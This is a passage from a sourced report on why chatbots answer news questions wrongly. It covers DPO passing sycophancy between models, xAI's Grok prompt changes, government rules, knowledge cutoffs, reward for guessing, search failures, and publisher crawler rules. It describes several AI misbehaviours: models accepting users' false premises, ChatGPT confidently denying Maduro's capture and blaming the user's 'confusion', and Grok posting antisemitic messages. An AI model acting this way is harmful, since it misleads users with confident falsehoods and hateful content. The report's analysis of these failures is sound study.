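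The cause was how the developers built their comparisons. In many pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, gives the reason for this method. Training one version of the model directly on the large model's answers lowered its scores, but training it to prefer them to the small model's answers improved its mathematics and coding. The large model was better than the small one at most tasks, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user who pushed back.

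DPO passed that habit on, although the data contained no obvious examples of it. Only 11 conversations in the dataset included a factual correction from the user, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. A political slant might pass between models in the same way, through pairs that each look neutral to a human reviewer. Blank and colleagues did not test for political slant, but the loss function would work the same way.

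*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role. This seems to contradict the OLMo 3 result, but the effect of preference training depends on the data. Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage. When they repeated that stage with pairs from the large and small Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. Companies therefore can't attribute sycophancy solely to users who enjoy agreement, because their own choice of training data matters a great deal.

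### System prompts and the Grok cases

A company can rewrite its system prompt in minutes, and xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 show how much a few lines can do.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. The company then started publishing its system prompts.

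In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI later attributed the posts to a separate software update, live for 16 hours, that added instructions describing Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said the underlying language model had not caused the posts. These explanations come only from xAI, but the behaviour started and stopped too quickly to have come from a new round of training.

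Less dramatic edits can matter more for ordinary questions. *The New York Times* reported in September 2025 that xAI's changes to Grok up to 11 July had moved its answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions and to the left on some others, mostly about social issues.

Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes searched for what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, though its prompt did not instruct it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was xAI's product, so it looked for the company's view. xAI responded by adding a prompt instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis.

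### Rules from governments

Chinese government rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. The standard also requires developers to reject any source of training text if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The rules can therefore influence a model's training text and fine-tuning as well as the filters around it.

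*Wired* separated some of these layers in January 2025 by testing DeepSeek-R1 in the company's own app, on another company's servers and on a *Wired* computer. The app sometimes began an answer on a sensitive subject and then deleted it. The other two setups didn't have that filter, but the model still gave some answers that followed the Chinese government's line. To offer R1 without those limits, Perplexity had to fine-tune it again, using about 40,000 prompts on subjects that China censors.

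In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

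The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply documentation and a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance sets no minimum score for models, so much of its effect depends on what each agency writes into its contracts.

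Unlike China's rules, the order does not apply to chatbots that companies offer to the public. It could still affect them, because a company may prefer to maintain only one version of its model. Both governments have made a political judgement about which answers count as distorted, and the only example the American order names is an ideology associated with the left. A right-wing slant would also violate the order's general wording, but an official who looks mainly for the named example could miss it.

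### Telling an instruction from a trained tendency

Outsiders can get a first clue to the source of a slant from its timing. A slant that appears overnight and vanishes the next day, as in Grok's posts about South Africa, probably comes from the prompt or other software around the model. Timing alone can mislead, because companies also change the models themselves without notice.

A better test is to run the same weights without the company's prompt. If the slant disappears, the prompt was at least part of the cause, and if it remains, it comes from training. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is to test the version the company sells to software developers, which often leaves out the consumer product's prompt. However, the company may still add hidden text or filters to that version, or supply a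 slightly different model.

A slant that also appears in answers about music or holidays is more likely to come from training than from the prompt, unless the prompt asks for it directly. When Graham and colleagues put five of their slanted economics answers into GPT-4.1's prompt instead of training on them, its answers about economics moved almost as far as with fine-tuning, but its answers on most other subjects moved much less. Giving it the role of a market-minded economist changed its tone more than its underlying politics.

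Prompts can also hide behavior that a model learned in training. After xAI told Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis, someone testing only the finished product might have concluded that the model had never looked to Musk for its opinions. The same weights could produce that behavior again if the instruction were removed.

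## Out-of-date memory and guessing

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. A little before 9 am Eastern time, *Wired* asked four chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen" (*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*). Marcus quotes more of the answer in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, including a passage that blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. ChatGPT could search the web, and Claude found ten news sources on the raid that morning.

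A model can give an answer like this because its stored knowledge is old and the system doesn't check it, even without slanted training data or a hidden instruction.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, so its training data included nothing from the 15 months before the raid. In text from before the cutoff, Maduro is president and the US has not invaded.

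The stated cutoff is only the date of the newest documents. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, perplexity is

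$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_\theta(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

The training corpus of RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose new releases contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that removes duplicates also missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Models trained on the Pile did match its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, largely because the Pile's developers had deliberately included that copy three times.

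Recent events are also underrepresented in training data because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A corpus collected a month after the pension bill became law would contain a few reports that the pension age is now 67 and many thousands of older pages that give it as 65.

The models in that study are now old. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked newer models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for event dates after which the scores fell. Grok 4's scores fell for events from late 2024 onward, which fits xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024. The scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell for events after September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, at February 2023 and December 2024, and the researchers suggest that later training may have only partly updated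 its knowledge.

The February 2023 drop is doubtful evidence for that. Scores for at least 11 of the models, from nine developers, dropped within the same eight days. A change in the questions, or in web text that all the developers use, seems a more likely cause than nine separate decisions about training data. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer almost half the questions about the period between its two drops, and a refusal lowers the score even if the weights contain the answer.

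Asking a chatbot for its cutoff is less reliable than measuring it. Grok 4's answer was about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's answer, September 2021, was two years before the measured drop.

### The decision to search

*Wired* called the denials "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and an old cutoff would have produced the same wrong answer both times. The Tow Center therefore blames inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches the web.

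The retest compares only two answers, and OpenAI could have changed the software around the model between them. Claude's answer to *Wired* is better evidence because it came on the same morning as ChatGPT's denial. Claude also began by stating that the invasion had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, but it then ran a search and gave a correct summary. Both models' stored knowledge was about a year or more out of date, so the cutoff can't explain why only ChatGPT got the answer wrong.

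Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so most products search only for some questions. In some products, the model's own output triggers the search. Others use a router, a program that examines each question and its context and decides which model and tools should handle it. CJR notes that companies don't disclose how their routers work and probably change them often.

Words such as "today" or "latest" are an obvious reason to search. The question about Maduro contained no such words, and a question about why one country invaded another resembles one about history. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognise questions that depend on the date without mentioning it. Routers can also fail for other reasons. Perplexity, which is built to search the web, also denied the capture, and its spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question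 as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the question therefore got fewer computing resources and possibly an answer based on old data.

A more basic problem arises when a model's output determines whether to search, because the judgement that its stored knowledge is good enough comes from that same knowledge. From stored knowledge alone, a model trained on text from 2024 cannot distinguish a true report of a surprising event in 2026 from a false premise. NPR's test rightly gave chatbots credit for denying that Ukraine had bombed its own monastery. But a chatbot that rejected every surprising premise from memory would do well on such a test and still deny that the US had captured Maduro. It would be sensible for chatbots to search before telling a user that a reported event did not happen.

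The Tow Center worries that a confident denial can persuade users that someone has deceived them. Perplexity's answer was that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". When a company advertises up-to-date answers, the Tow Center considers the failure to search a product defect, which seems fair for such a plain question about current events.

### Why models guess

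Even without a search, ChatGPT could have said that its information ended in 2024 and that it could not confirm the report. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest why models so often give a definite answer instead. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

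Like students in an exam, language models can gain points by guessing when they don't know the answer. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. A guess can never score below "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right.

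Now suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for guessing becomes

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, or more simply $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2.) "I don't know" scores 0 in both columns of the following table:

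| Chance that the guess is right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the 2025 version graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so they can end up choosing a method that makes a model guess more, even if nobody wants that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause false answers.

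An experiment in the *Nature* version shows how this could happen. The researchers had four leading models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. It also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change even though it removed two thirds of the errors.

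NewsGuard's audits show a similar trade-off. Non-answers disappeared in the same year that repeated falsehoods nearly doubled. But chatbots also gained more access to web search then, so the audits can't show that scoring was the cause.

### Facts reported only once

Guessing does the most damage on topics that the training corpus barely covers. Suppose someone reads a large batch of local news and finds that a fifth of the facts in it appear only once. About a fifth of the facts in the next batch will probably be new. Counting the facts that appear only once in a corpus therefore gives an estimate of how many facts it missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If those missing facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can only guess at them.

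Kalai and colleagues turn this into a minimum error rate for base models. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pre-training tends to make it small. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. If $s$ is 20%, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, even if the corpus contains no errors.

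A prime minister's name appears in thousands of training documents, so a model rarely gets it wrong if the office hasn't changed hands since the cutoff. The result of a town council vote may appear in only one document, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. Removing duplicates from the training data could make the model less reliable on widely reprinted news reports, because fewer copies remain. The training data contains no reports of events that happened after the cutoff.

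The theorem covers an idealised case in which every fact is arbitrary and has one correct wording. Models can also get a fact wrong even when it is repeated. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store such details.

### Objections and tests

False answers are unavoidable for a language model that has to answer everything, but a model that may decline can avoid them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false answers on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues dispute that false answers are unavoidable, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never be wrong, though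 it would be of little use for news.

Another objection is that benchmarks are only one source of overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also cause errors. OpenAI found that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This suggests that later training can make a model's probabilities a less reliable measure of its uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether benchmarks, human raters or something else is responsible. New scoring rules for benchmarks might change little if raters still preferred confident answers.

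Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. In their trial, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a stricter test on 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. An extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer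 was correct, the models largely ignored the threshold. A chatbot that often says "I don't know" may therefore be reacting to the wording of its instructions, and may abstain on questions it could have answered.

These results count against the proposed remedy more than against the explanation. The scoring argument is about what developers reward over months of work, and a sentence in a prompt can't undo that. Training with penalties has had mixed results. Moon fine-tuned one model to abstain at two thresholds, but it did not respond consistently to other thresholds. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained for one fixed penalty did better at high penalties than a confidence threshold applied from outside. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to develop the same large model twice, with and without penalties for wrong answers,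 and compare how often each version guesses.

The scoring argument also fits the Maduro case less well than it fits a forgotten birthday. Nothing in text from 2024 suggests that the US had captured Venezuela's president, so a model trained on it could give a very high probability to "That didn't happen". If that probability were 99%, the model's best choice would be to answer, even with a confidence threshold of 90%. A penalty for wrong answers discourages a model from guessing when its confidence is low, but here the model may have been confident because its training text was out of date, and only newer text could have corrected that.

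## Searching the web and summarising what is found

Claude got the question about Maduro right because it ran a search and found that morning's reports. But a search can also miss the right page, return a similar one instead, or return several that disagree, and the chatbot will write an equally fluent answer in each case.

### From a question to a cited answer

Companies disclose little about how their chatbots search for news, and *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) calls the process "largely opaque". However, the general steps are well known.

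The model begins by writing a search query. For the pension bill, the query should include Tuesday's date, because the search could otherwise return last year's bill. An English query about a local story in India will mostly return English pages. Sometimes the model needs more than one query. When asked why NASA had cut short a rehearsal for its Artemis II launch, Claude ran a broad search, then a narrower one, and found that the cause was a hydrogen leak.

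The search engine looks through an index, a stored and organised copy of pages its crawlers have collected. A page may be missing because it is too new, no crawler has found it, or the publisher blocks the crawler.

Next, the search engine ranks the pages. Older methods count the words that a page shares with the query and give rare words more weight. Newer ones turn the query and each page into long lists of numbers and compare the lists, often using cosine similarity. Search engines usually also consider other signals, such as how recent or popular a page is. These methods mostly measure whether a page is about the right topic, not whether it contains the fact the user wants. Two articles about the same flood can therefore rank almost equally even if only one has the latest death toll.

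Long prompts cost more to process, so software often copies only extracts from the top search results into the prompt. A fact near the end of an article may therefore never reach the model.

If the extracts disagree, the model has to choose between them or report the disagreement. When asked how much US tariffs had raised in the previous year, Gemini 3 Pro found estimates of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion. It answered with the highest, but the question was based on a BBC article that gave the figure as $240 billion.

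Finally, the model adds links. It may cite only some of the pages it received. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, reports that ChatGPT's API, which software developers use instead of the app, lists the pages received and the pages cited separately. Provenance audits check whether a linked page supports the sentence next to it.

### Two weeks of same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues tested this whole process from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 five-option questions per service a day, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots answered every question with web search on, which gave 12,600 answers. The last column of the table combines the team's figures with those in Stanford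 HAI's summary.

| Chatbot | Correct, all services | Correct, US & Canada | Correct, Hindi | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

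The average was 88.1%. In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but chatbots have clearly become much better at finding recent news.

The questions were easier than those of real users in some ways. Each one opened with the date, a strong hint to search that the question about Maduro lacked. Each also came with five possible answers, so a chatbot that had found only part of the story could rule some of them out. To measure the effect of these options, the team asked one day's questions in April both with and without them. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to 70–71% without. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro (11 points) and largest for GPT-4o mini (22), but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

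Three model judges graded the free-form answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them. They counted "I could not find" as wrong, so the roughly 30% of answers marked wrong include honest non-answers as well as false statements.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also came first. All the chatbots got the same questions, and the researchers estimate that writing them gave Gemini an advantage of at most about one point. Gemini led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points, so the order of those two means little.

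A larger uncertainty is whether the scores apply to the apps people use, because the team sent its questions through the companies' APIs. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared ChatGPT's answers to the same product questions in the app and through the API, and in 60.9% of pairs the two answers cited no website in common. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also found little overlap, using prompts about social bias and safety. GPT-5's 85% is therefore only a rough guide to the ChatGPT app's accuracy.

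### Where the wrong answers came from

The three language models that sorted the 1,497 wrong answers used eight categories, and the majority decided:

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in an unusable form | 137 | 9.2% |
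| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 67 | 4.5% |
| The chatbot misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The chatbot lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The top two categories account for 71.5% of the errors. The three judges all agreed on just over half of the cases, and each chose a different category for 141. A fixed order of priority settled those 141. Even if that rule wrongly put all of them in the top two categories, those categories would still account for 62% of the errors. But all three judges could share a mistaken view of what went wrong, and no person has checked a sample.

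A chatbot can summarise a page faithfully and still be wrong. On 9 February the team asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping sources commonly give 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10% and linked to an English-language industry site. Someone who checked the answer against its citation would have found that they matched.

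Still, the 10% figure may not be false, because the question did not mention the BBC and the two figures may cover different years or groups of workers. The test established only that GPT-5 missed the figure in that day's news. Other errors have a similar problem. The BBC reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season, chose "five million" and was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge such cases and believe that these have a limited effect overall.

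When news is breaking, a model that relies on the wrong page can make a plainer mistake. Asked a multiple-choice question in Arabic about how many people Morocco had evacuated from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir, GPT-5 cited reports of 50,000. The BBC's figure was about 180,000, and the reports probably described an earlier stage of the evacuation. Since 50,000 was not one of the options, GPT-5 chose 10,000, which neither the reports nor the BBC supported.

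The researchers sum up the table as a failure of "retrieval, not reasoning", but the two are hard to separate. One question was about the cost of an episode of a Canadian television series. The BBC's answer was less than C$5 million, or US$3.6 million. Claude found two pages with the Canadian figure and one that gave "about $3.6 million", and answered C$3.6 million. The search had returned the right information, but Claude apparently mistook US dollars for Canadian dollars. Suzgun and colleagues nevertheless list this case among the failures of retrieval and grounding. They also point out that the model writes the queries and selects the sources, so a better search engine alone would not remove all of the 71.5%.

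### What search adds, and why it adds less in Hindi

Switching off search lowered accuracy on the US and Canada questions by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 (Grok 4). Grok's wrong answers rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25. Its high score with search therefore depended on finding the news rather than on greater prior knowledge.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. The models write fluent Hindi, and the search experiment is further evidence that the language itself is not the main problem. Without search, GPT-5 did about equally well in both languages, getting about 60% of the Hindi questions and about 58% of the English ones right. With search, it scored 75% in Hindi and 89% in English.

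A simple model suggests how large the difference in search may be. Suppose search finds the needed fact for a share $r$ of the questions, the chatbot always answers those correctly, and it does as well on the rest as it would without search. If $g$ is its accuracy without search and $a$ its accuracy with search, then

$$a = r + (1-r)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

By this estimate, GPT-5's searches succeeded for about 73% of the English questions but only 38% of the Hindi ones. The true shares are probably higher, because a wrong page can make a chatbot less likely to answer correctly than if it had no page at all. Multiple-choice scores can hide much of the difference in search success, because chatbots often guess correctly when the search fails.

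Suzgun and colleagues suspect that chatbots often answer Hindi questions from English pages that report different details. In answers to Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other website, including every Hindi-language news outlet. But it received only 3.1% of those citations, so its rank is little evidence about the other 97%. In answers to Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% of the citations, against 2.2% for the leading Russian-language outlet, yet accuracy was 89.9%. Using English sources therefore can't by itself explain the Hindi gap. English pages may match local reporting less well for Indian stories, or the index may contain too few Hindi pages. Different spellings of Hindi names in the Latin alphabet could also make pages harder to find.

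The choice of stories explains only part of the gap. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education news, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. But when the researchers compared only questions about education, the chatbots still did worse in Hindi.

The location of the servers could matter too. The team sent every question from the United States. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so a user in India might get more Hindi pages and better answers. Sending the same questions from servers in both countries would show how much of the gap is due to location.

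### Questions with a mistake in them

For four days, the team also changed one detail in some of the US and Canada questions. After the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson died, one altered question asked for the birth name of his living son, Jesse Jackson Jr., as if the son had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson" instead of the correct "None of the above", and linked to Wikipedia's page about the son.

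On ordinary questions, the four chatbots in this test scored 88–96%. On 100 altered questions each, their accuracy was between 19% and 70%, where blind guessing among the six options would score about 17%:

| Chatbot | Flagged or corrected the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

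Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer turned out to be different abilities. Claude must have flagged the false premise but still chosen a wrong option on at least 32 questions, while Grok must have chosen the right option without flagging the premise on at least 11.

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that Grok's search often found the true facts even when Grok had not detected the mistake. But the right choice on the altered questions was to reject all the specific answers, and Grok may sometimes have done so without detecting the mistake, only because none matched what it had found. The scoring also gave no credit for some useful answers. If a user had confused the two Jacksons, the most helpful reply would point this out and give the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, but choosing that name from the options counted as wrong.

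Correcting a false premise probably matters more to the user than choosing the right answer. A chatbot that corrects the premise but then picks the wrong option has at least warned the user, while one that accepts the premise may strengthen a false belief and supply a link to go with it. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, except that the chatbot defers to the user's factual claims rather than their opinions, then looks for material that fits those claims.

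The fall in accuracy does not measure how often models get ordinary careless questions wrong. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the altered questions to be misleading, all of them were in English, and real users make other kinds of mistakes.

### Licences and crawler rules

All 2,100 of the original questions came from BBC articles, but three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC. The BBC bars AI crawlers in its robots.txt file and has threatened legal action against companies that take its articles without permission. A company that complies will cite the BBC less, however good its search is.

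Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, though Stanford HAI knows of no public agreement between the two. One possible reason is more aggressive crawling. Suzgun and colleagues cite a report by the security company DataDome that a single request for Grok to open a page produced 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of them identified as coming from xAI. The Gemini figures may be too low, because many of Gemini's citations are redirect links that hide the page they lead to.

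The three chatbots that cited the BBC most often had the three highest scores, so the ranking may partly reflect which systems can read the BBC. Access wasn't essential, since Claude got 90.4% right without citing the BBC, presumably because other outlets had reported the same facts. Fewer outlets repeat stories from less prominent publishers, so chatbots would probably do worse on questions about those stories.

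IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), from a British think tank, reports an experiment with 100 news queries in late 2025. The BBC did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above Google's search results. Gemini also belongs to Google. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, explains that a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but at that time it could not opt out of AI Overviews on the same terms. This difference is the most likely reason that the BBC was absent from Gemini and prominent in AI Overviews. OpenAI confirmed the reason for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT when a spokesperson, quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, said that the company respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News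 to keep their content out.

Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC had banned Perplexity's crawler. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such bans. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has told the operators of the outside crawlers it uses to do the same.

The effect of licences is harder to isolate. *The Guardian*, which has an agreement with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, and *The Telegraph* in 4%. But *The Guardian* was also Gemini's top source, at 53%, which an agreement with OpenAI cannot explain. *The Guardian* may be easier to find because many rival newspapers have paywalls or block crawlers.

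Germany offers a better comparison. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) reported an agreement that lets OpenAI use Axel Springer's journalism in answers as well as in training. A later study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, covers more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to German news questions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Two Axel Springer sites, welt.de and bild.de, supplied about 13% of the references in ChatGPT's web version but only 2% through the API.

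The licence may not be the whole reason, because both sites are among Germany's largest and the web version favoured well-known outlets in general. The share of public broadcasters also nearly tripled, from 12.2% through the API to 34.6% on the web. But the share of the two Axel Springer sites rose more than sixfold, which suggests that the licence gave them an extra advantage. OpenAI has not explained how it chooses sources, however.

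Licensing could slant answers in different directions in different countries. *The Guardian* leans left, while The Decoder describes both Axel Springer titles as conservative. But the average political leaning of the outlets that ChatGPT cited in Germany was close to that of the population. Neither IPPR nor the German study tested whether the answers reflected the political leanings of the sources they cited.

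Crawler rules may also affect how reliable the available pages are. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 40–50% of reputable news sites barred ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages for ChatGPT during a conversation, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites did. This difference in access could also affect future training text, but in live search it can change an answer immediately.

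These arrangements are changing quickly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and owners of all kinds of content as of April 2026. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that UK publishers have since begun signing AI deals with Google. In October, British news executives and editors called on the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*).

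Blocking a chatbot from a news site does not necessarily keep the site's stories out of the chatbot's answers. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four chatbots, with search on, about the subjects of 140 Canadian news articles. The answers covered at least some of an article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time when the article was behind a paywall and 70% when it was free. The chatbots usually found the same story elsewhere, although some cited paywalled pages directly. About half of the answers that covered an article's reporting differed from it in some way. Some differences may have been accurate details from other outlets, but a chatbot that can't read the original report depends on how well someone else retold it.

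## How models judge the credibility of a source

When outlets report a story differently, a chatbot's answer depends on which version it follows. A reader who knows the outlets might trust a news agency over an anonymous blog. A model can do something similar only if its training has linked sources with reliability, or if something in the retrieved text makes it more likely to follow one page than another.

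### Learning which sources are reliable

In pre-training, a model learns to predict a careful report on a pension bill and an invented one in the same way, with no label marking either as true. The text still contains clues to credibility. Facts from a careful source tend to recur in other documents, so learning them helps the model predict more text, while false claims often appear alongside other false claims. Some pages also include their web address or the outlet's name, and developers can add this information themselves.

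Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to use a source's track record. They gave famous people random code names and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on definitions of those names, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Separate questions and answers about the code names always agreed with the first source and contradicted the second.

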